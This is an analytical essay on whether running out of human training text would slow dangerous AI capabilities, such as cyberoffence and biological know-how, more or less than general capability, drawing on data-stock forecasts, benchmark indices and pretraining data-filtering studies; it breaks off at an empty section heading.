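# Would running out of training data slow dangerous AI capabilities more or less than general ones?

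## Training data and what running out of it means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote. Developers have improved these models partly by training them on more text, but the supply is finite, and AI progress might slow if it runs short. Governments and AI companies worry most about a few capabilities that could cause severe harm: cyberoffence (breaking into computer systems), the know-how to make biological weapons, persuasion, and the ability to carry out long tasks without help. A shortage of text could delay these dangerous capabilities either more or less than it delays general capability, which is performance across many unrelated benchmarks.

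Forecasters began asking whether training data would run out because so much past progress came from scale. "There is a serious bottleneck here," Tamay Besiroglu of the research organisation Epoch AI told Fortune (2024), adding that developers who hit a data limit can no longer scale up their models efficiently. If hacking skill turns out to need little new text, forecasters who expect a data limit to slow it along with other capabilities are making a serious mistake.

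### How models use text

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. A token is a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. Researchers track the average error of these predictions, called the pretraining loss, and a lower loss is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with a model predicting the word after "I really like". The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to "chocolate", and the loss is the average of such values over a whole test text.

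Post-training then shapes the pretrained model with examples, ratings or rewards. Reinforcement learning, one form of post-training, has the model attempt tasks and reinforces whatever earned a reward. When software can check the result, for example by running tests on a program, nobody has to write out the right answer first. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) says this is the stage that teaches the company's models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Synthetic data is training material that a model wrote or transformed. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, NVIDIA researcher Tramel (2026) gives the example of a model rewording a sentence about California's solar power while keeping every figure.

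Pretraining is the stage that needs text by the trillion tokens, and the need grows with the model. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found, in a study nicknamed Chinchilla, that the best split is about 20 tokens for each parameter, the parameters being the adjustable numbers inside a model. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.4 trillion tokens. Training costs roughly six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so the two rules combine into

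D = √(20C / 6)

where D is the number of tokens and C the total number of operations. A hundred times more compute goes best with a model ten times larger and ten times more text.

### Epoch AI's estimate

The best-known forecast of when training data will run out comes from Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) published the first version in *Will we run out of data?* and rebuilt it two years later. In their summary of the new version, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

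The estimate starts from the size of Google's index, a stand-in for the part of the web that search engines reach. The index holds about 250 billion pages (the range is 100 billion to 1.2 trillion). An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the total is about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that accounts for the uncertainty in each factor gives a median of 510 trillion.

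Much of the web is too poor in quality to train on. From experiments with filtered web pages, Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it without much loss in performance. They also estimated that training on the usable text several times is equivalent to having three to five times as much of it. If 20% is usable and repetition multiplies that amount by four, 510 trillion tokens become about 400 trillion, which is close enough to the headline figure given the width of the interval.

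The demand forecast gives equal weight to two methods. The first extends the historical trend, in which the largest training sets grew about 2.4-fold a year. Meta trained Llama 3, a large open model of 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. At that growth rate, the largest training sets would reach 36 trillion tokens in 2025, 86 trillion in 2026, 207 trillion in 2027 and 498 trillion in 2028, passing the estimated stock of 300 trillion between 2027 and 2028. Because growth is exponential, the enormous uncertainty about the stock shifts the date by only a few years. A stock of 100 trillion tokens would last until about 2026, and one of 1,000 trillion until about 2029.

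The second method projects how much compute the largest training run will use, then uses the formula above to calculate how much text that run needs. The run projected for 2028 uses 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and needs about 410 trillion tokens. Combining the two methods gave a median date of 2028 for when the stock would be fully used, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

Developers mostly don't stick to the 20 tokens per parameter assumed above. They "overtrain" smaller models on more text because smaller models cost less to run, which matters a lot to a company serving millions of users. Overtraining by a factor of five means using 100 tokens per parameter. At the same compute, that takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, which is roughly one extra year of growth and moves the projected date from 2028 to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 takes ten times as much text and moves the date to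 2025. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by a factor of about ten.

### The forecast in late 2026

The 2024 forecast deserves some caution, given how much the 2022 version had to be revised. That version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages can beat curated collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. They also showed that a model can benefit from several passes over the same text, which raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five. The estimated stock depends on what developers know how to do with text, as well as on how much of it exists.

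Newer designs move the estimate in the opposite direction. Tramel's lecture describes frontier models as exclusively "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters. It reports that the performance of these models starts to decline after about two passes over the same text, compared with about four for older designs.

Leading companies no longer publish how many tokens they train on. Among open models, the largest count in Tramel's February 2026 chart is about 40 trillion tokens, well short of the 86 trillion that the historical trend implies for this year. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) reports a somewhat faster trend from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, with datasets doubling every eight months. The open models fall short of that trend too. Some of their tokens are also synthetic, so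 the counts overstate how much human text they were trained on.

For closed models, one can estimate the amount of training text from compute. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations to train, according to a New York Times figure that *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026) repeats. The formula then gives the amount of text such a run would use at different degrees of overtraining.

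| Tokens per parameter | Overtraining | Text used by a run of 10²⁷ FLOP | Full use of the stock in the 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | 58 trillion tokens | 2028 |
| 100 | 5× | 130 trillion | 2027 |
| 614 | about 30× | 320 trillion | no projection |
| 2,000 | 100× | 580 trillion | 2025 |

The third row uses the ratio that Tramel fits to large open models, counting only the parameters active for each token. Counting all the parameters gives the same models a ratio of 36 tokens per parameter, and by that count they are hardly overtrained. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts frontier models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. So the largest runs of 2026 may have used a fifth of Epoch AI's median stock or all of it, and public information is not enough to tell which. The calculation probably overestimates the text used, since the octillion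 may include reinforcement learning, which needs little new text.

Based on compute alone, the forecast looks too early. The training run it projected for 2028, at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, is fifty times larger than GPT-6 Astra's. If training compute doubles every five months, as in the Stanford figures, developers will reach that size in a little over two years. If it grows only as fast as the world's total AI computing capacity, they will need more than three years. Emberson puts that growth at 3.3-fold a year in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A developer who does not overtrain would therefore use all the available training data around 2029 or 2030.

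Access has meanwhile become harder. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes an academic publisher that lets AI products look up passages in its books but doesn't allow training on them, and a system in closed testing that quotes a price to any crawler requesting a page. It also cites a Pew Research Center finding that more than a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's launch show significant signs of AI authorship. Villalobos and colleagues had assumed that the web's text grows by up to 10% a year, but the human-written part must be growing more slowly than the whole.

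Adding private text to the web data would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, even though social media platforms and messaging apps hold about a quadrillion tokens each, by one estimate. It would also mean training on people's private messages. Paying people to write would add text slowly. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

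### What stops, and three ways to be short

Running out of training data means that developers can no longer improve the next model by giving it more text of the same kind. They can still reuse the text they have, so a developer who has used the whole stock in 2028 can use it again in 2030. They can also keep enlarging the model. In a simple calculation with the text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, Villalobos and colleagues found that developers could use up to about a hundred times more compute this way before the gains level off. After the shortage arrives, models can therefore still learn any dangerous skill that existing text already teaches, and later, larger models may learn it better.

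A total token count also doesn't show which kinds of text are missing. In an essay on data bottlenecks, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates three kinds of shortage. A quantity shortage is a lack of additional data like the data a developer already has, such as more Wikipedia articles. A quality shortage is a lack of data that show the same skill done better. The web has plenty of mathematics, for example, but far fewer step-by-step expert solutions to hard problems. A coverage shortage means the training set has no data on some skill or subject. Forethought's example is a finished financial spreadsheet, which shows what a good model of a company looks like but not how the analyst built it.

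Epoch AI's forecast estimates the quantity of training data, with an allowance for quality, but not how well the data covers particular areas, such as a single language. A shortage can be severe in one area even when the world total is large. According to Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, Chinese makes up only 1.3% of the content on the web, and the Chinese government now plans to build national datasets by 2028. A total of 300 trillion tokens, mostly in other languages, is of little help to a developer who wants a model trained heavily on Chinese sources.

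Patel and Han's experiment shows how much data quality can matter by itself. They trained small models on combinations of the publicly known training methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had the same effect as 12 times more compute, and better model designs had the same effect as 3.7 times more. By the Chinchilla rule, a run of that size (10¹⁹ FLOP) needs only about 6 billion tokens, and the 2019 collection already held 9 billion. The amount of data was therefore probably not the constraint, and most of the gain must have come from choosing better pages. Patel and Han warn that larger models may benefit less from better data, because they have the capacity to absorb mediocre text without harm.

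### Whether the limit already binds

Around the turn of 2025, many people in the field thought pretraining was reaching its limits. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining as we know it would end because "we have but one internet". Elon Musk claimed soon afterwards that AI had exhausted all human data, but OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* rejects that framing. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) reported growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer. But in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, announced "No walls in sight!" after a large jump in performance between two versions of the model.

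For two years outsiders could do little more than compare such statements. Then, in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that began to produce major results in mathematics. This means the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

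Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Kaplan's curve for Anthropic's models also falls over time.

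So pretraining stalled, or nearly did, and then recovered. A data shortage could explain the stall, but so could other causes, such as model size. Nesov, a commentator on the forum LessWrong, ties the arrival of larger flagship models to the chips needed to serve them. Google and Anthropic would be able to serve such models in 2026 and 2027, and companies that rely on Nvidia's chips would follow later. On this account, models stayed small because companies lacked the hardware, and they are now growing again. This explanation fits the industry better than it fits OpenAI, whose models' loss dropped sharply before the hardware Nesov expects it to use was due.

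The recovery rules out the strongest version of the claim, that human text had run out by 2025 and pretraining could improve models no further. It is weaker evidence that text is plentiful, because OpenAI's developers may have found more text, used the old text better or added synthetic data, and the published figures do not separate these. The figures may also contain some error. The test set is small, and Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. A limit that matters more for dangerous capabilities is that OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code. Developers can generate new code and check it by running it, so a fast-falling loss on code is poor evidence about subjects where they cannot do this, such as laboratory biology.

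Forethought holds that scarce high-quality text made progress in 2025 slower than it would otherwise have been, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. It offers no measurement of the slowdown, and one would be hard to get because we can't observe how 2025 would have gone with more high-quality text. The claim about new techniques has good support. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Progress in general capability has not slowed since. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that above what the earlier trend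 for reasoning models predicted. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, even think it plausible that post-training alone could get today's pretrained models to superhuman AI research.

The limited supply of good text probably already lowers the return on pretraining, by an unknown amount, but it has not stopped progress. That progress has been uneven. Epoch AI found that it accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared on three of the four measures it examined. The fourth was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to write working code and cannot use outside tools. Progress on WeirdML continued at its old rate, possibly because developers had not used reinforcement learning to train models on similar problems.

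## How to compare the slowing of two capabilities

AI skills have improved unevenly so far, which suggests that a shortage of text would not slow them all equally, so forecasters probably can't treat AI progress as having a single speed. To compare the effect on different skills, suppose two laboratories have the same chips, staff, research ideas and stock of existing text. One of them then stops getting new human data, meaning text that people wrote, whether from the web, a publisher or a paid expert. It can still reuse its old text, generate synthetic text and train its models on tasks that software can check. The other laboratory carries on as before. Any later difference between their models is the effect of the shortage.

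The comparison needs the second laboratory because progress changes speed for many reasons. If models' hacking skills improved more slowly in 2028 than in 2026, the cause might be a lack of chips or a run of bad research ideas. A forecaster who compared only the two years would attribute the whole slowdown to data.

### A lower rate and a later date

One effect of a shortage is slower progress. Suppose that in one year the supplied laboratory's models gain ten points on a hacking test and the cut-off laboratory's models gain four. The shortage has then cut progress by 60%. A percentage is useful because points on a hacking test can't be compared directly with points on a biology test.

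People who worry about dangerous capabilities usually care more about dates. They want to know when models will cross a danger threshold, a level of skill that may require further testing or better safeguards. Leading developers set these thresholds for themselves in published frameworks. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, every member company has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

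The length of the delay a data shortage causes depends on how far away a capability threshold was, as well as on how much progress slows. If a shortage halves the rate of progress in some skill, a threshold that was two months away is delayed by two months, and one that was two years away is delayed by two years. So two skills can slow by the same percentage and still have very different delays.

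If models have already crossed a capability threshold, a shortage of training data cannot delay that crossing. A laboratory that runs out of new data still has its old models, and anyone who has downloaded one still has a copy. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, describes the misuse risk from releasing a dangerous model's weights (its parameters) as persistent and irreversible.

If only closed models have crossed a threshold, a data shortage could still delay open-weight models, which anyone can download, in crossing it. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in general capability. The lag in cyber skills was six to seven months, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

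### A model with invented numbers

A small model shows how the same shortage could slow three skills by different amounts. All its numbers are invented. A skill improves with three inputs, which are general text, domain data (material about the skill's own field) and practice on tasks that software can check. Each input grows by one unit a year, and the skill's yearly progress is a weighted sum:

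progress = (a × growth in general text) + (b × growth in domain data) + (c × growth in practice)

The weights a, b and c add up to one, so every skill advances by one unit a year when all three inputs are growing. In the cut-off laboratory, both kinds of text stop growing, and progress falls to c units a year. The table applies this to a threshold one unit away, which the supplied laboratory reaches in 12 months.

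| Skill (invented weights) | General text | Domain data | Practice | Cut in progress | Time to threshold | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberoffence | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50% | 24 months | 12 months |
| Biological know-how | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% | 120 months | 108 months |
| Broad benchmark average | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 70% | 40 months | 28 months |

With these weights, one dangerous skill slows less than the broad average and the other slows more, so whether "dangerous capabilities" slow more than general ones would depend on which skill is measured.

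The delays differ far more than the cuts do. If the shortage cuts progress by a fraction s, and the threshold is d units away, then

delay in months = 12 × d × s / (1 − s)

As s approaches one, the delay grows without limit, so small errors in the weights can greatly change the forecast for a skill that depends heavily on text. If practice had a weight of 0.2 in biology instead of 0.1, and domain data had a weight of 0.4, the delay would drop from 108 months to 48. It would take very good data to tell those two cases apart.

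A capability that slows more can still have the shorter delay if its threshold is closer. If the biology threshold is a tenth of a unit away and the cyber threshold stays where it was, the biology delay is about 11 months, slightly shorter than the cyber delay of 12, even though progress has slowed by 90% in biology and only 50% in cyberoffence.

The comparison also depends on which text runs out. If only general text stops growing, cyberoffence and biology each lose 40% of their progress and the broad average loses 50%, so both dangerous skills slow less than general capability. If only domain data stop growing, cyberoffence loses 10%, biology 50% and the broad average 20%, so biology slows more than general capability and cyberoffence slows less. A developer could plausibly face either case, since the web might stop supplying new text while specialist journals keep publishing, or specialist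 publishers might restrict access to their archives while the web stays open.

The comparison also depends on spillover, which is improvement in one skill from training on others. In the model, general text already raises all three skills at once, and practice might too. Suppose practice on programming problems teaches an AI habits of careful reasoning that help it with biology, so that biology's weights become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Biology then loses 70% of its progress, the same as the broad average. The more spillover there is, the less it matters that a field has few checkable tasks of its own.

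The weighted sum also assumes that inputs can stand in for one another, so that more practice partly makes up for missing text. The opposite assumption is that a skill's level equals the smallest of its three inputs. If the inputs start out equal and text stops growing, further practice achieves nothing, and all three skills stall together whatever their weights. If practice starts out behind text, models can keep improving until practice catches up, and then they stall.

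Capability jumped from GPT-4o to o3 with hardly any change in pretraining loss, so text cannot have been an absolute limit on GPT-4o's successors. Practice may be a lasting substitute for text, as in the weighted sum, or it may have been the scarcest input in 2024 and have been catching up since. Only the second explanation implies that progress will stall once practice catches up, and we can't distinguish the two before then.

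### What goes into "general" capability

The broad average in the table needs a real counterpart, and the best-known one is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index describes how it combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale. Most models have taken only some of the tests, so a simple average would reward a model for skipping the hard ones. Epoch AI instead estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, much as examiners compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

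expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise around that difficulty. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. If a model improves from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

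Differences in index scores can be roughly converted into time. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If a shortage halved the current rate for a year, the cut-off laboratory would end up 7 points behind, or about six months of progress.

Gaps between existing models don't convert as reliably from points to months. The open-weight models trail closed ones by four months and 8 points, but 8 points would be nearly seven months of progress at the average rate. This is probably because progress comes in jumps. A new closed model can open a large gap in points overnight, while the lag in months grows only a day at a time.

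A percentage slowdown depends on the scale used to measure progress. Epoch AI notes in its FAQ that when it launched the index, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. If that still held, halving the index's growth from 14 points a year to 7 would mean that time horizons grew 2.6-fold in a year rather than sevenfold. A year's progress would fall by half in points but by more than 70% in hours. The delay would be the same on both scales, because models would take twice as long to reach any given level. Months of delay are therefore the safer measure for danger thresholds, as long as one also states how far away the threshold was.

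The larger problem is the index's mix of benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, includes TriviaQA, a test of quiz questions, and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs real software. Both count as general capability. A model can learn an obscure fact only if some text contains it, but it can practise repairing software as long as there are programs to break and tests to run. A shortage of new text should therefore slow gains in factual recall much more than gains in software repair.

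Using the invented numbers again, suppose a test of obscure facts has a weight of only 0.05 on practice and a programming test has a weight of 0.5. The shortage cuts progress by 95% on the fact test and 50% on the programming test. The same 90% loss in biology would then be smaller than the general loss if the general index contained only fact tests, and larger if it contained only programming tests.

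The real index leans towards programming and similar skills, at least for today's models. Once models answer nearly every question on an old quiz correctly, their scores on it barely differ, so harder tests determine their ranking. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards fields such as mathematics and reasoning, where software can often check the answer. The index may well therefore understate how much a text shortage would slow growth in the breadth of a model's factual knowledge, which is part of what most people mean by general capability.

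Ho and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks matters by refitting their model 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random. The yearly improvement mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units on the paper's own scale, compared with 0.55 for the full set. This is reassuring about the overall trend but less so about the mix of benchmarks, because random subsets of a collection that leans towards mathematics will usually lean that way too.

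The index's versions for single fields also can't show which skill is improving faster. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every field's score to match the general index's overall pace. Mathematics and programming would therefore rise at the same overall pace on these charts even if one were improving faster. The charts can still show a sudden jump in one field. The general index uses almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a cyber version.

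### The argument for equal slowing

Many people would expect a shortage to slow dangerous and general capabilities by about the same amount. The argument runs as follows.

1. Dangerous skills consist mostly of general ability.
2. A shortage of human data slows general ability.
3. So the shortage slows dangerous skills and general ability alike.

The second premise is plausible because a shortage of good text probably already lowers the return on pretraining. Correlations between test scores support the first premise. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not just to having many of them. If models that do well on one test also do well on unrelated ones, a common ability may explain all the scores.

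An early study of this kind was "Safetywashing" (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues. They computed a general capability score for a range of models and compared it with benchmarks that researchers had presented as measures of safety. Scores on many of those benchmarks closely tracked general capability. Models with higher general scores also tended to know more hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking, as the first premise implies. But the models of 2024 had little of the extended reinforcement learning that now drives progress, so those correlations may not hold for current models.

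In later work on newer models, Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both tests put the models in the same order. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of this agreement only reflects progress over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, so benchmarks that span many years correlate even if they measure separate skills.

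Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for the common ability more directly. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores, called a component, that accounts for the most variation between models, then the next best sum, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and its weights were all positive, so doing better on any test raised the general score. The second was much smaller and barely distinguishable from chance. It separated models that are good at working with computers but weak at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. It is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models dominated the first group.

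Half the variation is a lot for one number to explain, but it leaves plenty of room for separate skills. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement noise, so some of the remainder must be error. Researchers also disagree about the number of abilities. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method for evaluating AI, contrasts a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that the factors such studies extract depend strongly on the models and tests the researchers choose, which helps explain the disagreement. None of Epoch AI's benchmarks cover persuasion or the laboratory skills needed to make a pathogen, so for those skills the first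 premise rests on analogy.

Even if the first premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, as the model with invented numbers shows. Before the shortage, cyberoffence, biology and the broad average each rise by one unit a year. Tests of a series of models from those years would show perfect correlations, with a single component explaining all the variation. When new text runs out, yearly progress falls by 50% in cyberoffence, 90% in biology and 70% in the broad average. The three had risen together only because all their inputs were growing together. Rank correlations would not reveal the split even after the shortage began, because each new model would still beat the last on all three tests, though by much less in biology than in cyberoffence.

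The argument therefore also requires that the link between dangerous skills and general ability would hold if one input ran out. Epoch AI's analysis of Claudiness describes two possible worlds that bear on this. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability, so gains spill over completely from one skill to another. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all, using separate data and training for each. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but a data shortage would slow skills equally only in the deep one.

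Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer work, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI regards developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy practice material for each industry if skills transferred freely. But it adds that developers might be buying this material even though training on it also transfers well to other skills.

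The arrival of reasoning models was closer to a real test, because developers changed one input on a large scale by adding practice. On the measures where progress accelerated, Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as their predecessors. The exception was WeirdML. In the component analysis, it had a weight of 0.26 on general capability, not far below the highest weight of 0.30. By that standard it is a general test, yet progress on a newer version of it did not accelerate with the rest. Only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed. But if the result holds, a skill can track general capability closely for years and still respond differently when developers add an input, and it might do the same when they lose one.

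## What a model loses when a field's data are removed

No outsider has yet been able to study a laboratory that ran out of new text, but researchers have studied data filtering, which means removing chosen material from a training set before training. They train one model on the full set and another on the same set without, say, the medical text, and then compare the two. This is clearer evidence than the arrival of reasoning models, because only one input changes. But filtering takes away more than a shortage would, because it removes a field's old text as well as any new text.

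### Facts to read and skills to practise

How much a model loses probably depends on whether ability in the field rests on facts, as in a quiz, or on skills the model can practise, as in software repair. However much it practises, a model won't learn who served as third mate on a particular whaling voyage in 1846 unless some text in its training data gives the name.

In 2022, well before the first reasoning models, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that language models were bad at rare facts. They counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, got about a quarter of the questions right when roughly ten documents mentioned both, and more than half right when ten thousand did. When the team retrained a smaller model without some of those documents, its accuracy on the matching questions fell, which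 showed that the documents themselves had caused the higher accuracy.

However, GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model trained on English pages, learned some basic French from stray quotations (Rathi and Radford, 2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*). A language has regular patterns, so each French sentence is evidence about many others. The names on a crew list have no such patterns, so knowing the first mate's name doesn't help a model predict the third mate's.

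Some cases are harder to classify, such as an undocumented software interface, which is a set of commands that a program accepts but that nobody has described in writing. The exact name of the command that cancels an invoice is as arbitrary as a sailor's name. A model without access to the program has to guess it, but may guess well because it has read about thousands of other programs and programmers follow conventions. A model that can run the program can do much better. For example, it can send a command, get an error message about a missing date, add the date and try again. After enough attempts, it could document the interface itself.

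So whether a model must read a fact depends on whether it can easily test its guesses. Guesses about software are unusually easy to test because programs run in seconds and often produce error messages. A laboratory experiment on a virus can take days and may fail without any indication of why. A model can therefore learn many facts about software through practice, which is not true of most facts about viruses.

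### Removing medicine, biothreats and viruses

Rathi and Radford removed medicine from the training text of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects because models that small are too weak for tests of dangerous skills to be informative. They used a classifier to mark each token as medical or not, then replaced the medical tokens with blanks. For comparison, they trained other models on text with whole medical documents removed.

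They measured the damage as lost compute. For each filtered model, they estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical papers equally badly. This was one seven-thousandth of the compute they actually used for the largest model with blanked tokens, and about one-thirtieth for the largest model with dropped documents.

These ratios can be converted to model sizes, because compute grows with the square of model size when the number of tokens per parameter is fixed. Blanking tokens left the 1.8-billion-parameter model about as good at medical text as an ordinary model of 22 million parameters, and dropping documents left it about as good as one of 330 million. The 22 million figure should be treated with some caution. It is well below the smallest model in the study, so the factor of 7,000 apparently depends on extending a trend line beyond the measurements.

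The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Biology scores fell slightly when the researchers blanked tokens, and scores in other subjects didn't noticeably change. Filtering hurt larger models more, because the unfiltered models improved at medicine faster with size than the filtered ones did.

Dropping documents probably did so much less damage because it left in medical remarks from articles about other subjects, such as farming or war, and the models must have learned a good deal from them. A real shortage would leave such remarks in place too. If medical journals closed their archives to AI developers, newspapers would still report on medicine. The factor of 30 is therefore a better guide to a shortage than the factor of 7,000, although even 30 applies only if the developer also loses the old journals.

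In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied knowledge closer to the actual danger. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing the roughly 8% of pretraining documents that contained several terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. They then tested the models on public multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons.

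Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, though random guessing should score 25%. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading were about the same as the unfiltered model's. But the unfiltered model wasn't an expert either, because the researchers had trained it only until it reached 50% on the original test. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a much stronger model would lose from filtering.

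In a further test, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with a summary of the paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well on these, so filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to read a passage and use it.

O'Brien and colleagues contrast this result with attempts to filter out toxic language, which have not reliably made models safer. They suspect that filtering works better on precise scientific knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small set of documents that a filter can catch. A tendency such as rudeness requires no particular fact, so a model can learn it from almost any part of its training data.

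The same approach works on protein language models, which read proteins instead of text. These models learn to fill in hidden parts of a protein's sequence and can then predict which mutations are harmful. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained such models at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They scored each model by how closely its ranking of mutations matched laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match.

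On viral proteins, the unfiltered models' score rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest, while the filtered models' score rose by only 0.071, or 36% as much. On all other proteins, both kinds of model gained about 0.23, with the filtered models gaining 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. The 36% figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 13% to 60%, partly because the researchers had only 31 sets of viral measurements.

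Removing the data mostly harmed predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza. The harm tended to be greatest for the virus families that the unfiltered models predicted best. This suggests that removing the influenza data had little effect because the unfiltered models had probably learned little about influenza proteins beyond what they could learn from other proteins.

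Filtering also harmed predictions of viral fitness, roughly how well the virus still functions, more than predictions of protein stability. Stability depends on physical rules that apply to all proteins, so a model can learn much about it from the proteins of bacteria or mice. Even within one field, filtering did less harm to predictions that rely on general rules than to those that rely on details specific to the field.

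Where the missing data still exist, retraining can restore the lost ability cheaply, as Maiwald and colleagues found.

### Removing hacking material from production models

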